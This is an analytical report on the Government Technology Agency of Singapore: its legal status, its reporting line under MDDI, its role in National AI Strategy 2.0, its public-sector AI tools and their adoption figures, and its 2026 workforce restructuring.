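# GovTech Singapore's Role in Public Sector AI under National AI Strategy 2.0 and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information

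## How GovTech came under the digital ministry

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) builds and operates digital systems for the rest of the Singapore government. Parliament created it in 2016. It now reports to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 8 July 2024. MDDI also leads the National AI Strategy 2.0 (NAIS 2.0), Singapore's second national plan for artificial intelligence, which the government launched in December 2023 and updated in May 2026. MDDI's *COS 2026* (2026), a summary of what the ministry told Parliament in that year's budget debate, lists both the strategy and building digital government among the ministry's priorities.

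The ministry also oversees two other bodies whose work is close to GovTech's. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops the digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) leads on national cybersecurity.

### A statutory board and its functions

GovTech is a statutory board, not a department of the ministry. A statutory board is a public body that is set up by its own Act, has its own board and staff, and answers to a minister. Section 4 of GovTech's Act makes it a body corporate. Legal Wires' *Government Technology Agency Act 2016* explains that this lets it sign contracts, hold property and go to court in its own name. No one can dissolve it without Parliament's approval.

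According to GovTech's *Financial Statements* (2025), MDDI controls the agency as its "supervisory ministry", and GovTech must follow policies and instructions from MDDI and other ministries, such as Finance. Section 8 of the Act also allows the minister to give it directions.

Because GovTech is separate from the ministry, the national budget does not count its staff as MDDI's. *The Revenue and Expenditure Estimates for the Financial Year 2026/2027* (Ministry of Finance, 2026) lists 1,286 permanent staff for MDDI, all of them in the ministry's headquarters programmes and CSA. The ministry pays GovTech a grant, and GovTech hires its own people. Their salaries and related contributions came to about S$840 million in the year to March 2025.

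GovTech gives its objectives as putting information technology and related engineering to use in services that benefit Singapore, and developing the skills to deliver them. Six activities follow from that:

- advising the Government on national needs and policies in the field;
- providing, developing, implementing or operating systems and services in the public sector, or directing and facilitating such work by others;
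- ensuring that public sector systems are secure and reliable;
- supplying public bodies with consultancy, project management, manpower and facilities;
- buying technology for the public sector, and for any other organisation that the minister designates and that agrees to it;
- promoting skills and professional standards in the public sector.

On national policy, then, GovTech advises and recommends. On the government's own systems it acts.

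The list does not mention artificial intelligence, but *Government Technology Agency Act 2016* (2016), the official text on Singapore Statutes Online, defines info-communications technology broadly enough to include it. The definition covers any technology people use to gather, store, work with or send information, from a payroll database to a chatbot that answers questions from the public. In the budget papers, the Ministry of Finance calls GovTech the "functional leader" for government technology and explicitly puts data and AI first among the capabilities the agency has to raise across the Government.

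The Act also gives GovTech some authority over the bodies it serves. When the bill was before Parliament in August 2016, a speaker for the opposition Workers' Party (2016) quoted GovTech's power "to issue directives, codes, standards and guidelines for the public sector" on the architecture and use of technology. The Act defines the public sector to include the Government and all public authorities, so this power covers ministries and other statutory boards.

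Part 7 of the Act deals with security and reliability. According to Legal Wires' outline, GovTech can issue a directive, then monitor whether public bodies comply, require remedial measures and demand information. Legal Wires leaves open how specific a directive has to be and what notice a body should get before GovTech orders a remedy. Part 8 sets out a weaker arrangement for companies and similar bodies that provide an essential service with government support, in which the responsible minister can ask GovTech to act.

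GovTech takes instructions from one ministry but can instruct all of them on technical matters. That would be awkward for an ordinary department, and it helps explain why the government has changed who the agency reports to more than once without changing its job.

### Creation in 2016 and the move to the Prime Minister's Office

In January 2016 the government decided to merge the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA) with the Media Development Authority, and to spin off a separate agency as the government's chief information office (Digital News Asia, *New agency aims to be a ‘govt startup’ for Singapore’s Smart Nation*). The merged agency became IMDA. The separate agency became GovTech, which early reports called GTO, and it was to take over all the functions of IDA's Government Chief Information Office (GovInsider, *Singapore’s GTO to have ‘expanded mandate to grow new tech’*). IDA had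 been responsible for both the infocomm industry and the government's own computers. IMDA took over responsibility for the industry and GovTech for the computers, which is still roughly how they divide the work.

The Government Technology Agency Act came into force on 1 October 2016. At its launch six days later, GovTech (2016) named artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies it would use to improve public services. A Workers' Party speaker traced the agency's underlying task to the National Computer Board (NCB), which was formed in 1981 with computerising the civil service as one of its core functions.

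The arrangement lasted seven months, until 1 May 2017, when GovTech began reporting to the Prime Minister's Office as part of a new Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG). "Smart Nation" is Singapore's national digitalisation programme. *SNDGG and MCI to merge from October 2023* (2023) describes the group's two parts. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office chose and planned the main national projects and drove the government's digital transformation, and GovTech was its implementing agency.

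According to GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*, the planning office brought together the Digital Government Directorate of the Ministry of Finance, the Government Technology Policy department of MCI, and the existing Smart Nation Programme Office. The directorate owned and managed the platforms that individuals and businesses used across the whole of government, including the login service SingPass and the open data site data.gov.sg, as GovTech's *Supplementary Information* (2017) records. Before May 2017, then, the Ministry of Finance owned key platforms, MCI had a technology policy unit, and GovTech did the engineering.

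Vivian Balakrishnan, then the minister in charge of Smart Nation, said policy, planning and implementation were brought together in the Prime Minister's Office so that the government could "quickly and decisively roll out" its digital platforms. He wanted major progress within a year on digital identity, electronic payments and a national network of sensors.

Janil Puthucheary became the minister in charge of GovTech. Ng Chee Khern became the senior civil servant heading SNDGG, which set the plans that GovTech carried out, and stayed on as chairman of GovTech's board. A committee of ministers led by Teo Chee Hean, then a deputy prime minister, oversaw them.

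### The merger of 2023 and the new name of 2024

The next two events were a merger and a renaming. The merger changed who administered the group to which GovTech had belonged. Almost nine months after the merger began to take effect, the ministry took a new name that included "digital" to match work it was already doing.

On 12 September 2023, the government announced that SNDGG would merge with MCI's digital development functions to form an enlarged Smart Nation Group (MDDI, *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge*, 2023). MCI contributed its work on the digital economy, digital inclusion, security, and the regulation of infrastructure, data and online activity. SNDGG contributed the Smart Nation strategy and the digitalisation of government services. MCI kept its separate role in government information policy and public communications, so the merger was narrower than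 the announcement's headline suggests.

The new group would be "part of the Prime Minister's Office and administered by MCI", and MCI would begin administering it on 23 October 2023. The announcement does not define "administered", and other details were to follow over the coming months. It gives the practical reason that digital issues involved both sides, which were already designing and carrying out strategies together.

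Under the merger, the "status and structures" of the statutory boards and agencies on both sides would not change, nor would the political office-holders or the appointments at GovTech, IMDA and CSA. Puthucheary, by then a Senior Minister of State at MCI, remained in charge of GovTech. The agency kept its Act and its separate legal existence, and the merger did not move its engineers into the ministry. Above GovTech, the policy and planning side of SNDGG joined the MCI teams that dealt with the rest of the economy and society.

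The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024), which set out Lawrence Wong's incoming Cabinet on 13 May 2024, announced that MCI would become MDDI from 8 July. The stated reason was that the new name reflected the ministry's role in driving the national digital agenda. Information policy, media development and public communications would stay with the ministry.

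Neil Parekh, a member of Parliament, then asked the reason for the name change and how it would add urgency to digital development. In its written answer for the sitting of 6 August, MDDI (2024) referred to the merger of the previous October, called the new name "a natural progression from our expanded work scope" and said it reflected "the role we already play". The rest of the answer mostly describes work in progress, including digital trade agreements, AI governance, the broadband network and the national digital identity system. It identifies no power, agency or budget that came with the name, so by the ministry's account GovTech's functions did not change on 8 July 2024.

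The Cabinet list of May 2024 also suggests that the renaming was not meant to move the Smart Nation Group out of the Prime Minister's Office. The list announced the ministry's new name but left the group with Teo Chee Hean, by then a Senior Minister in that office. Josephine Teo, the minister at MCI, was to assist and advise the Prime Minister on Smart Nation strategy, and Puthucheary was still responsible for GovTech.

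### The formal position in 2026

Does the Smart Nation Group still belong to the Prime Minister's Office? MDDI's own description is that it does. In MDDI's *DD/SAD/AD/SM (Policy and Strategy), National AI Group*, a recruitment notice from 2026, the ministry repeats the formula of 2023 almost word for word, with its new name in place of the old. (The National AI Group, which carries forward NAIS 2.0, sits inside the Smart Nation Group.)

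In the budget for the financial year 2026, however, the Ministry of Finance lists a Smart Nation Group Programme that "comes under the MDDI Headquarters", with S$118.1 million and 278 permanent staff. The same budget lists nine programmes under the Prime Minister's Office, and neither the Smart Nation Group nor GovTech is among them.

Both descriptions can be true, because a group can belong to the Prime Minister's Office while another ministry employs its staff and pays its bills. "Administered by" probably means this. But a recruitment notice is weak evidence on a constitutional question, and a budget is evidence of who pays for the group, not necessarily of who is responsible for it.

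The Prime Minister assigns departments and subjects to ministers by notification under Article 30 of the Constitution. The 2025 notification, which took effect on 23 May of that year, should settle whether the Smart Nation Group falls under the Prime Minister or under Digital Development and Information. Legal Wires' *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Ministerial Responsibility) Notification 2025* lists a schedule for each but not the entries under them, so it doesn't show which one covers the Group. The 2024 Cabinet list is no longer a guide either, because Teo Chee Hean has since retired from office, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025).

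The minister in charge of GovTech is Jasmin Lau, who is also Senior Minister of State at MDDI and Acting Minister for Manpower, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ms Jasmin LAU*. At MDDI she ranks below the full minister, who heads the ministry. It is unclear from their titles how the two divide decisions about GovTech, or which of them gives it formal directions under the Act. Both hold posts at MDDI, which GovTech names in its accounts as its supervisory ministry.

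GovTech also receives money through MDDI and has its own line in the ministry's budget, the Government Technology Agency Programme. The programme has S$669.3 million for the financial year 2026, which is 7.2 per cent more than the revised figure for 2025 and a little over a fifth of the ministry's operating expenditure. About S$610 million of it is grants to the agency.

None of the S$669.3 million counts as development expenditure, a category that still included S$88.1 million of GovTech's money in 2024. The ministry reclassified the spending in 2025, reasoning that GovTech keeps improving its software after building it, so it was inaccurate to treat each system as a one-off project.

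The budget line is a poor measure of GovTech's size because most of the agency's income comes from service fees, presumably paid mostly by the public bodies it serves. In the year to March 2025, GovTech and its subsidiary took in S$2.01 billion in fees and S$489 million in government grants, and spent S$2.37 billion. The ministry's money still matters, since they would have run a deficit of S$275 million without the grants.

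## Who sets direction and who carries it out under National AI Strategy 2.0

Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister, launched NAIS 2.0 on 4 December 2023, six weeks after MCI began administering the Smart Nation Group. The ministry and the group jointly issued the launch press release, MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0 to Uplift Singapore's Social and Economic Potential* (2023), without GovTech. The strategy is a policy statement, not a law, so it cannot add to GovTech's legal powers, but it does show which bodies the Government expected to do the work.

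### Three systems, ten enablers, fifteen actions

Singapore's first AI strategy, from 2019, relied on national projects in areas such as education, healthcare and security. By 2023 the Government wanted AI to spread more widely than a few flagship projects allowed. *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry that Singapore's contact point at the OECD added to the organisation's policy database, calls this change a shift "From Projects to Systems".

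The Singapore Government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) groups the work into three "systems": the organisations that drive AI activity, the people who do it, and the infrastructure and rules they depend on. Each system contains several areas of work, called enablers, and each enabler has one or two actions for the following three to five years.

| System | Enabler | Actions |
|---|---|---|
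| Activity Drivers | Industry | 1. Attract AI centres of excellence to companies and explore them for whole sectors; 2. Strengthen AI start-ups |
| | Government | 3. Improve Public Service productivity, with new benefits for citizens |
| | Research | 4. Update national AI research plans |
| People & Communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI creators; 6. Raise the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 |
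| | Capabilities | 7. Get more enterprises using AI; 8. Train workers sector by sector |
| | Placemaking | 9. Establish a physical site for the AI community |
| Infrastructure & Environment | Compute | 10. Bring in much more high-performance computing |
| | Data | 11. Build skills in data services and privacy technologies; 12. Unlock government data for the public good |
| | Trusted Environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose; 14. Raise the baseline for security and resilience |
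| | Leader in Thought and Action | 15. Make Singapore an international partner on AI innovation and governance |

Most of the plan is about the economy. Only Action 3 is entirely about the government's own use of AI, though Action 12 covers data that public bodies hold, and Actions 13 and 14 set expectations for AI in general.

### What Action 3 gives to whom

The Government enabler is meant to serve an economic purpose as well as improve public services. Public bodies are meant to be early customers for commercial AI tools, bought off the shelf or customised, and to show other organisations what AI can do. One of the examples, a tool that lets citizens report municipal problems without first working out which agency to contact, matches the OneService chatbot. According to GovTech's *Developing the OneService chatbot to improve municipal services*, the agency developed it with the Municipal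 Services Office, which already ran a reporting app. The chatbot sorts a complaint into a category, such as illegal parking, and picks out details like the location.

Action 3 spreads responsibility for such projects across the government. In fields such as healthcare and education, the agencies with the specialised knowledge, technical capability and regulatory tools are to develop and lead their own AI strategies. For functions that every public body needs, such as finance, human resources and service delivery, the agencies that already lead those functions are responsible. They have to choose which work AI could improve and "build internal capabilities to deliver business outcomes". So the Government did not expect them to hand every problem to a central engineering agency.

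The centre's remaining role is to coordinate resources. The action lists central funding to support or scale up promising uses, data sharing between agencies, access to high-performance computing and engineers, "facilitative policy guidelines", and AI courses for different groups of staff, from senior managers to operational officers. It assigns these tasks to "the Government" without specifying a body.

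None of the fifteen actions assigns GovTech a task by name, though the strategy does name other agencies. Action 7, on enterprises, credits IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the agency that supports local companies, with a programme to help firms build digital skills. Action 15 cites Pair, an AI assistant for public officers, as a government tool that has won Singapore attention abroad, but doesn't identify its maker. MDDI's *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)* (2023) attributes Pair to Open Government Products, "one of our GovTech teams".

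GovTech's role in Action 3 therefore comes from its Act and from the ministry that directs and funds it, so the ministry can expand or shrink GovTech's AI work without amending the strategy.

### Action 12 and the missing data concierge

Under Action 12, the Government undertook to "selectively unlock" more public sector data for AI projects that serve the public good. It would also assess whether to set up a "data concierge" to help researchers, companies and other AI developers find suitable datasets. Where a dataset was closed, the concierge would broker an agreement to share it. It could also work with agencies to collect data a client needed and, in selected cases, help private companies combine their data. An evaluation framework would include the public benefit of each request as a factor.

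This was a promise to study an idea, with no agency named to run it. By May 2026 the concierge had disappeared from the plan. In its update that month, the Singapore Government instead described two other ways to open up data:

- Amendments to the Public Sector (Governance) Act, due to take effect in the second half of 2026, clarify how public agencies can share data with bodies outside government for public policy purposes.
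- The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Data System is to support access to real-world public sector data and to datasets from publicly funded research.

The update doesn't identify who operates the data system or assign GovTech a role in either measure. The amendments cover data sharing by agencies themselves, which is quite different from having a central office negotiate on an applicant's behalf. The ministry or GovTech may do some of the concierge's work under another name, but no body has publicly taken on the role set out in 2023.

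### The chain of direction in 2026

The National AI Council, which Prime Minister Wong chairs, is the most senior body under the strategy. The Government set it up in February 2026 to "provide strategic direction and drive Singapore's AI agenda", according to Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy*. Its best-defined work so far is economic and centres on four national AI Missions, which are meant to transform advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare. Public administration is not one of the four sectors, although the healthcare mission will obviously involve public hospitals. The council's published aims do not include choosing or approving AI projects for ministries.

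MDDI is primarily responsible for developing and implementing NAIS 2.0, according to the OECD entry, which still uses the ministry's old title. Within MDDI, this work falls to the National AI Group, and the government directory lists He Ruimin, the Government Chief AI Officer, as the group's head. An older directory page lists a division called Government within the group, with two directors and a deputy director. The directory doesn't describe duties, so the division's responsibility for the Government enabler is only inferred from its title.

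Another part of the Smart Nation Group, Smart Nation Group – Digital Government (SNDG), sets broader digital government policy. In January 2024 the Smart Nation Group joined MCI, two business promotion bodies and Google Cloud in announcing measures to speed up AI adoption in government and industry, according to TechNode Global's *MCI, DISG, SNG, EnterpriseSG, and Google Cloud unveil new initiatives* (2024). GovTech was not one of the announcing bodies.

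In 2017 the Government split the work roughly so that SNDG made policy and GovTech delivered it, but SNDG now does some delivery too. A recruitment notice, MDDI's *Assistant Director / Senior Assistant Director (AI Transformation), SNDG*, advertises a job leading a "small pod" with product, consulting and engineering skills. The pod goes into an agency, finds a problem worth solving and redesigns the workflow around AI, with three to six months to achieve a measurable result. Its leader has to narrow, change or stop work that is unlikely to achieve enough, even if it makes "an attractive AI demonstration".

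During that time the pod's leader is "co-accountable" for solving the problem, and remains accountable until the new workflow has shown credible value. The agency is then supposed to "adopt, own and extend" it. The notice doesn't mention GovTech, so it is unclear when an agency should expect help from a pod and when it should go to GovTech's engineers.

The leaders of common functions have a separate line of authority. The Public Service Division, in the Prime Minister's Office, manages the civil service as an employer, so it is the obvious lead for human resources. The Ministry of Finance would presumably lead finance. Neither Action 3 nor the 2026 update assigns these roles by name. The update refers only to "Functional Leaders", with whom the Government will apply AI to corporate functions and to services for citizens and businesses. GovTech is one of these leaders, since the Ministry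 of Finance's budget papers give it that title for government technology, and it also builds for the other functions.

Other public bodies also have AI engineers. The update lists GovTech among agencies with specialist AI teams, alongside the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which serves the police and other home affairs services, and the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), a public research body. All three are to "develop and deploy solutions that meet operational needs". HTX could therefore provide an AI system for the police, though in at least one case the police used a GovTech system.

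### What the May 2026 update added

The Government released the update on 20 May 2026. MDDI's factsheet, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), lists one refreshed priority for each of the ten enablers and records that Placemaking is now called Ecosystem Integration. The priority for the Government enabler is to "embed AI more deeply across Government".

The 2023 strategy was mainly about getting AI into the public service. By 2026 a set of central tools was in wide use, and the Government's aim became to make AI a routine part of the work. Pair, AIBots and two other central tools are to remain the common base. In 2023 the Government promised to raise AI literacy and offer targeted courses, and now every public officer will complete an AI literacy course. Updated guidance on generative AI sets stronger expectations for data security, accountability and oversight where the risk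 is higher.

The Government also wants to move "beyond pilots". In 2023 it proposed incubator programmes to find uses for AI. One such programme, LAUNCH!, has since supported more than 60 proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether an idea can work. The Urban Redevelopment Authority used one to halve the time needed to prepare draft tender conditions for government land sales. The Land Transport Authority's tool cut the reporting time for a vulnerability assessment from two weeks per system to one day.

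The Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) built a tool that scans financial statements for possible disclosure problems. According to the update, the tool more than doubled the regulator's oversight capacity. The update does not explain how these gains were measured, so they are best read as the agencies' own estimates. ACRA's account of the difficulties is more informative. Its staff found generative AI unpredictable and had to measure success by consistency and regulatory compliance as well as accuracy. An outside engineering team could not easily have made these judgements about ACRA's work.

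GovTech's name appears in four places in the update:

- It developed a machine-learning tool that helps the police detect and block scam websites.
- It worked with OpenAI and ServiceSG, which runs centres where residents can use government services in person, on a chatbot that guides citizens to schemes and services.
- It has one of the specialist AI teams.
- One of its groups ran a coding workshop, which the update mentions in a photo caption.

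Only the entry on specialist teams describes future work for GovTech. It is the closest either document comes to assigning the agency a task by name, but it lists GovTech as an example, after the words "agencies such as". The update also features Litmus and Sentinel, GovTech's services for testing and safeguarding AI applications, but does not link them to the agency.

### How centralised is responsibility?

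Outside accounts sometimes give GovTech a larger role. GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* attributes Singapore's fast adoption partly to "consolidating the oversight over its multiple AI deployments to a single body", which it identifies as GovTech.

This is right about tools, since GovTech builds platforms that any agency can use, so agencies don't each have to buy or develop their own. GovInsider contrasts this with the United States, where agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI as of 2025 and each applies government-wide policy according to its own capacity. GovTech's power to issue directives to public bodies also gives some legal basis for saying that it has an oversight role.

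But Action 3 leaves agencies to decide what to use AI for and to answer for the result. The examples in the update fit this. PUB, the national water agency, uses AI to predict which areas may flood and to direct its response teams. The Ministry of Education developed its own tool for practising languages, and the Ministry of Home Affairs launched a tool that helps people file police reports. In its chapter on trust, the Singapore Government also writes that healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure "each require domain expertise and ownership".

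Singapore is closer to the American arrangement than GovInsider's contrast suggests, in that both leave individual uses of AI to agencies. Singapore's agencies, however, have more shared tools and more central support, which comes from the ministry, the Smart Nation Group and the specialist teams as well as GovTech.

In May 2026, even the minister in charge of GovTech had still not settled how far it should influence other agencies' use of AI. In *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*, delivered on 18 May, Lau (2026) told staff about a recent conversation with Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister. Lee had asked what she was doing to spread AI across the public service. She replied, "But I'm in charge of GovTech, not the whole public service." Lee answered that this was exactly why she should work out how GovTech would "lead the way", and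 she promised to think about it.

The anecdote comes from a speech meant to motivate staff, and Lau may have overstated her surprise. According to the budget papers, GovTech was already expected to raise AI capability across the Government, so the idea was not new. Still, she had been in the post for about a year, and her first instinct was that other agencies' use of AI was outside her job. She also told staff that the leadership had taken time to agree on "what GovTech needs to become", though that discussion covered the agency's whole purpose, not just AI.

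By the time of the speech, Lau had accepted the wider role, telling staff that GovTech was "also responsible for spreading good use of AI across the public service". She warned that others would call it careless if it moved too fast and behind the times if it moved too slowly. The update, released two days later, does not assign any single agency to lead AI use across the public service.

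## Building AI tools and getting them used across the public service

Action 3 leaves each agency to decide what it wants AI for. The agency can then use an existing tool, build on a GovTech platform, test an idea in an incubator or hire a company. GovTech helps agencies choose with an online catalogue of its central products, which has a search bar and a chatbot that suggests products for a given task. In GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore's platform helps agencies find the right tools*, Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, says GovTech promotes its platforms because "if people do not know about them, they cannot use them".

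### An agency's options

The quickest option is a central tool like Pair, a general AI assistant for tasks such as research and writing. GovTech's *AI and Data in Singapore's Government* confirms that the agency builds and operates Pair. Officers log in on a government device, and GovTech lets them enter data classified as Normal, Sensitive or Restricted. That permission is probably the main reason to use Pair instead of a public chatbot.

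SmartCompose, another GovTech tool, drafts replies to enquiries from the public. Transcribe turns recorded speech into text. The May 2026 strategy update lists it as a central tool but does not say which team runs it. All three tools suit work that is much the same in every agency.

Officers can use AIBots to build chatbots that draw on their agency's own documents, which GovTech's *For government agencies* calls "internal information sources". For example, a human resources team could give a bot its leave rules so that staff can ask it about them. Pair now has a similar feature, and officers have used it to make more than 7,700 custom assistants for their agencies' workflows. The update doesn't explain when an officer should prefer one product to the other.

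An agency that needs a full application can build one on GovTech's PlatformAI. This makes sense when the agency has engineers, or can borrow some, and the AI has to work as part of a larger service. The update's chapter on government gives no figures for PlatformAI, so it is hard to judge how many agencies use it.

An example that doesn't involve AI suggests how much time shared components can save. In *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, Lau (2026) told Parliament that the Health Sciences Authority had a new system for enforcing the law on vaping running in three weeks. The agency combined a case management tool and an automation tool from GovTech and its Open Government Products team. Lau estimated that building the system from scratch would have taken months.

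When an agency doesn't know whether AI can do a job, the LAUNCH! incubator gives teams resources and expertise to build a proof of concept. The update does not name the incubator's operator. Hackathons are a smaller way to start. GovTech's first, in 2025, drew about 600 public servants, according to Migrant Times' *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers* (2026). One of the projects, Markly, helps teachers mark handwritten exam papers, and 18 schools were testing it in June 2026.

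The last option is to buy from a vendor. In a July 2026 letter to staff, which GovTech (2026) also sent to the media, GovTech's chairman, Chng Kai Fong, argued that using vendors works well when an agency can specify its goals clearly in advance. That is hard to do for an AI project. The accounting regulator, for example, had to change its measures of success once it saw how unpredictable generative AI was. A vendor is a safer choice for a product that already exists, or for specialised expertise that the Government lacks.

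GovTech also influences how vendors work. It provides commercial AI coding assistants to contractors as well as government developers, under standards for secure development, safe AI use and data protection.

In June 2026, GovTech was testing another central tool, AI Assistant Desk, and planned to release it more widely later that year. It is meant to give each officer a personal assistant based on AI agents, which MDDI (2025) describes as tools that can start and carry out actions such as sending emails or updating records.

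### What the adoption figures measure

By May 2026, Pair had reached over 80 per cent of public officers, and more than 73,000 were using it each month. GovTech puts the total at about 150,000 officers, so around 49 per cent used Pair in a typical month.

The monthly figure is better evidence of habit than the share of officers "reached", which includes those who tried Pair once and never came back. Eighty per cent of 150,000 is 120,000 people. If most of them still work for the Government, about 47,000 had tried Pair but were not using it in a given month. Even the monthly figure may count officers who asked only one question that month.

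The same gap between total and weekly active users appeared during Pair's trial. Pair gained over 11,000 users in the first two months, while GovTech reported about 4,500 active in a week.

Neither figure shows whether Pair is useful. Testing that would mean comparing the time or quality of work with and without it, including the time officers spend checking and correcting what it writes. Similarly, the Government says officers have created more than 31,000 bots with AIBots, about one for every five people in the public service, but that figure doesn't show how many are still used.

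A team at an Open Government Products event noticed that medical social workers spent long hours writing up case notes, and built Scribe to transcribe and summarise their conversations. Social workers rewrote the summaries that were badly organised, so the team let users choose the topics and writing style. Lau told Parliament that Scribe now saves an average of 36 minutes of documentation per conversation, and that more than 100 social service agencies use it. She did not say how the time saving was measured, but a count of users would not have shown that the first version's summaries needed rewriting, at least for a while.

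Lau raised the same problem with GovTech's staff at the townhall in May. She worried about officers who proposed AI for one task after another because their bosses wanted to see it in their plans. She warned that AI can become something "we reach for as a reflex action", and that people then stop questioning its output. She wanted officers to think about where a workflow needs more human involvement, and told GovTech to set the example. A target for monthly users would not help with this because it does not distinguish careful use from reflexive use.

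The Government is responding mainly with training. Besides the AI literacy course for every officer, it plans leadership programmes and role-specific training. MDDI is also setting up an Institute of Digital Government with the Civil Service College to teach digital, data, design and AI skills. Lau said officers should be able to "tell whether the output is good or not". This ability is a much better test of the training than the number of people who complete it, although completions are far easier to count.

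### SHERLOCK and CLAIR

SHERLOCK, the Land Transport Authority's tool from the LAUNCH! incubator, cuts the time needed to report on a vulnerability assessment from two weeks per system to one day. That is a 90 per cent saving if two weeks means ten working days, but it may not include the work of finding the weaknesses.

The accounting regulator, ACRA, uses a tool called CLAIR to scan financial statements. The claim that CLAIR more than doubled "oversight capacity" presumably means that ACRA can examine over twice as many statements with the same staff.

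The Singapore Government's strategy update names no outside evaluator for either result. It also leaves out error rates, which matter because a one-day report that misses a serious weakness is worse than a two-week report that catches it. For CLAIR, the important figures would be how many of its warnings are real problems and how many real problems it misses. It would also help to know how many of the 60-odd proofs of concept went into regular use, since the update describes only three and governments naturally pick successes for strategy documents.

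ACRA's team describes moving from a proof of concept to a "proof of value", which shows that a tool is worth having. The team may well have better evidence of that than the Government has published.

### Chat.Gov.SG and shared responsibility

Most of these tools are for public officers, but Chat.Gov.SG, a chatbot that helps people find government schemes and services, serves the public directly. Its mistakes can therefore reach people who have no way of spotting them. In May 2026 the Government described it as though it were already in use, but it was still in beta testing three months later, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

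According to the strategy update, ServiceSG, part of the Public Service Division, built the tool in partnership with GovTech and OpenAI. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* also lists MDDI as a developer. Neither source explains how the work was divided, so it is unclear who wrote the instructions for the model, who checks its answers or who decides when it is ready to leave beta.

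SupportGoWhere, the Government's portal for support schemes, explains the limits more clearly to users in *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*. The chatbot summarises official websites and content that SupportGoWhere maintains, but it does not decide who is eligible or submit applications. Users have to go to the agency that runs the scheme for those, so that agency remains responsible for the decision. GovTech and the Public Service Division also told CNA that the chatbot does not replace helplines or officers.

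Under this arrangement, the agency will correct the mistake if the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they may qualify. The arrangement works less well when the chatbot fails to mention a scheme, because the person may never contact the agency, and then no one will notice the error. SupportGoWhere has nearly 300 options across 31 agencies, so omissions are quite likely.

The Public Service Division promises recommendations based on people's "needs and circumstances", but SupportGoWhere tells users not to share personal or sensitive information. Someone looking for help with debt or illness may find it hard to describe their situation without sharing such information.

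### From managing projects to owning products

On 15 July 2026 GovTech announced that it would change its workforce in three phases over two years. Until then many of its staff had managed projects that vendors delivered. In future it wants teams that build, run and keep improving products, as it already does with the login service Singpass. It therefore needs more software engineers, product managers, designers, and data and security specialists, and fewer people to manage projects and vendors.

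| | First phase (July) | Second phase (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Retained or redeployed | 102 | 106 |
| On or eligible for retraining | 110 | 106 |
| Retrenched (made redundant) | 93 | 38 |
| Total | 305 | 250 |

The second-phase figures come from *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs* (Koh, 2026), which also reports GovTech's estimate that the whole exercise will affect 7 to 9 per cent of its 3,900 staff, or about 270 to 350 people. "Affect" must mean losing a job here, since the first two phases alone covered 555 people, or 14 per cent of staff. With 131 retrenched so far, another 140 to 220 people could lose their jobs in the third phase, more than in the first two together.

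Even so, GovTech expects to end up with more staff than it has now, and Koh found around 270 vacancies on the government jobs portal in October.

Chng denied in his letter that AI had caused the cuts: "This is not an AI-driven downsizing exercise." He wrote that the shift had begun years before the current wave of AI. The pattern of the cuts supports him, although an employer has reasons to make such a statement. GovTech is hiring software engineers, whose work AI has changed a great deal, and retrenching people whose roles centre on traditional project delivery. The Public Service Division said that the layoffs were not part of a wider restructuring of the public service, according to CNA's *GovTech layoffs not part of wider restructuring in public service* (2026).

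On 4 August, MPs questioned the ministry about the decision. Kenneth Goh asked whether GovTech had consulted the Government and whether it could have spread the job losses over a longer period. MDDI (2026) answered that GovTech had consulted it and that it supported the plan. For several years GovTech had relied on natural turnover and targeted hiring, but the mix of staff had not changed enough. Retraining was also limited in pace and scale. Chng wrote bluntly in his letter that the leadership could have stretched the change over many years but chose not to, because each year of delay left critical systems older.

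Patrick Tay asked about age, length of service and the selection criteria. MDDI replied that GovTech had first worked out which roles it needed, then assessed each person's fit for them and made the final decisions centrally. People aged 40 to 49 made up 42 per cent of those leaving and 42 per cent of everyone in the first phase. Those leaving had served a median of 5.4 years, compared with 6.0 for those retraining. These figures are evidence that GovTech did not single out workers in their forties or long-serving staff, though MDDI did not publish the shares for other age groups.

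Andre Low asked how many of the 93 officers had been interviewed for vacant posts and offered one. MDDI gave no number. It said that, where a suitable path existed, GovTech had retrained and redeployed its own staff before considering outside recruits, and that it and its partners had found more than 300 relevant job openings. EconoTimes' *Wong Seeks Wider Government Tech Role as 36 GovTech Officers Leave* (2026), citing a later reply from the ministry, reports that 36 of the 93 had left by 30 October. Of those 36, 11 had found work, 14 were getting help with their job search, and 11 had not used that help.

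The first phase of cuts covered one central function and six "Forward Deployed Teams", and GovTech expects later phases to cover the rest of those teams. These teams are apparently the staff GovTech places in other agencies, where about 1,600 of its engineers work. An agency may therefore lose the person who managed its vendor before it gains a team that can build tools. MDDI said GovTech would work with agencies to keep critical projects supported.

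Prime Minister Wong spoke about the restructuring at GovTech's tenth anniversary dinner on 5 November. AsiaOne's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities; restructured workers will continue to be supported* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a technologically strong Government", not just a strong technology agency. He said policymakers and technologists would have to work together much earlier, because otherwise engineers have to turn complicated rules and exceptions into systems that are harder to build and maintain. He wanted agencies to develop more of their own expertise, with GovTech setting high standards and taking on problems too difficult for the agencies.

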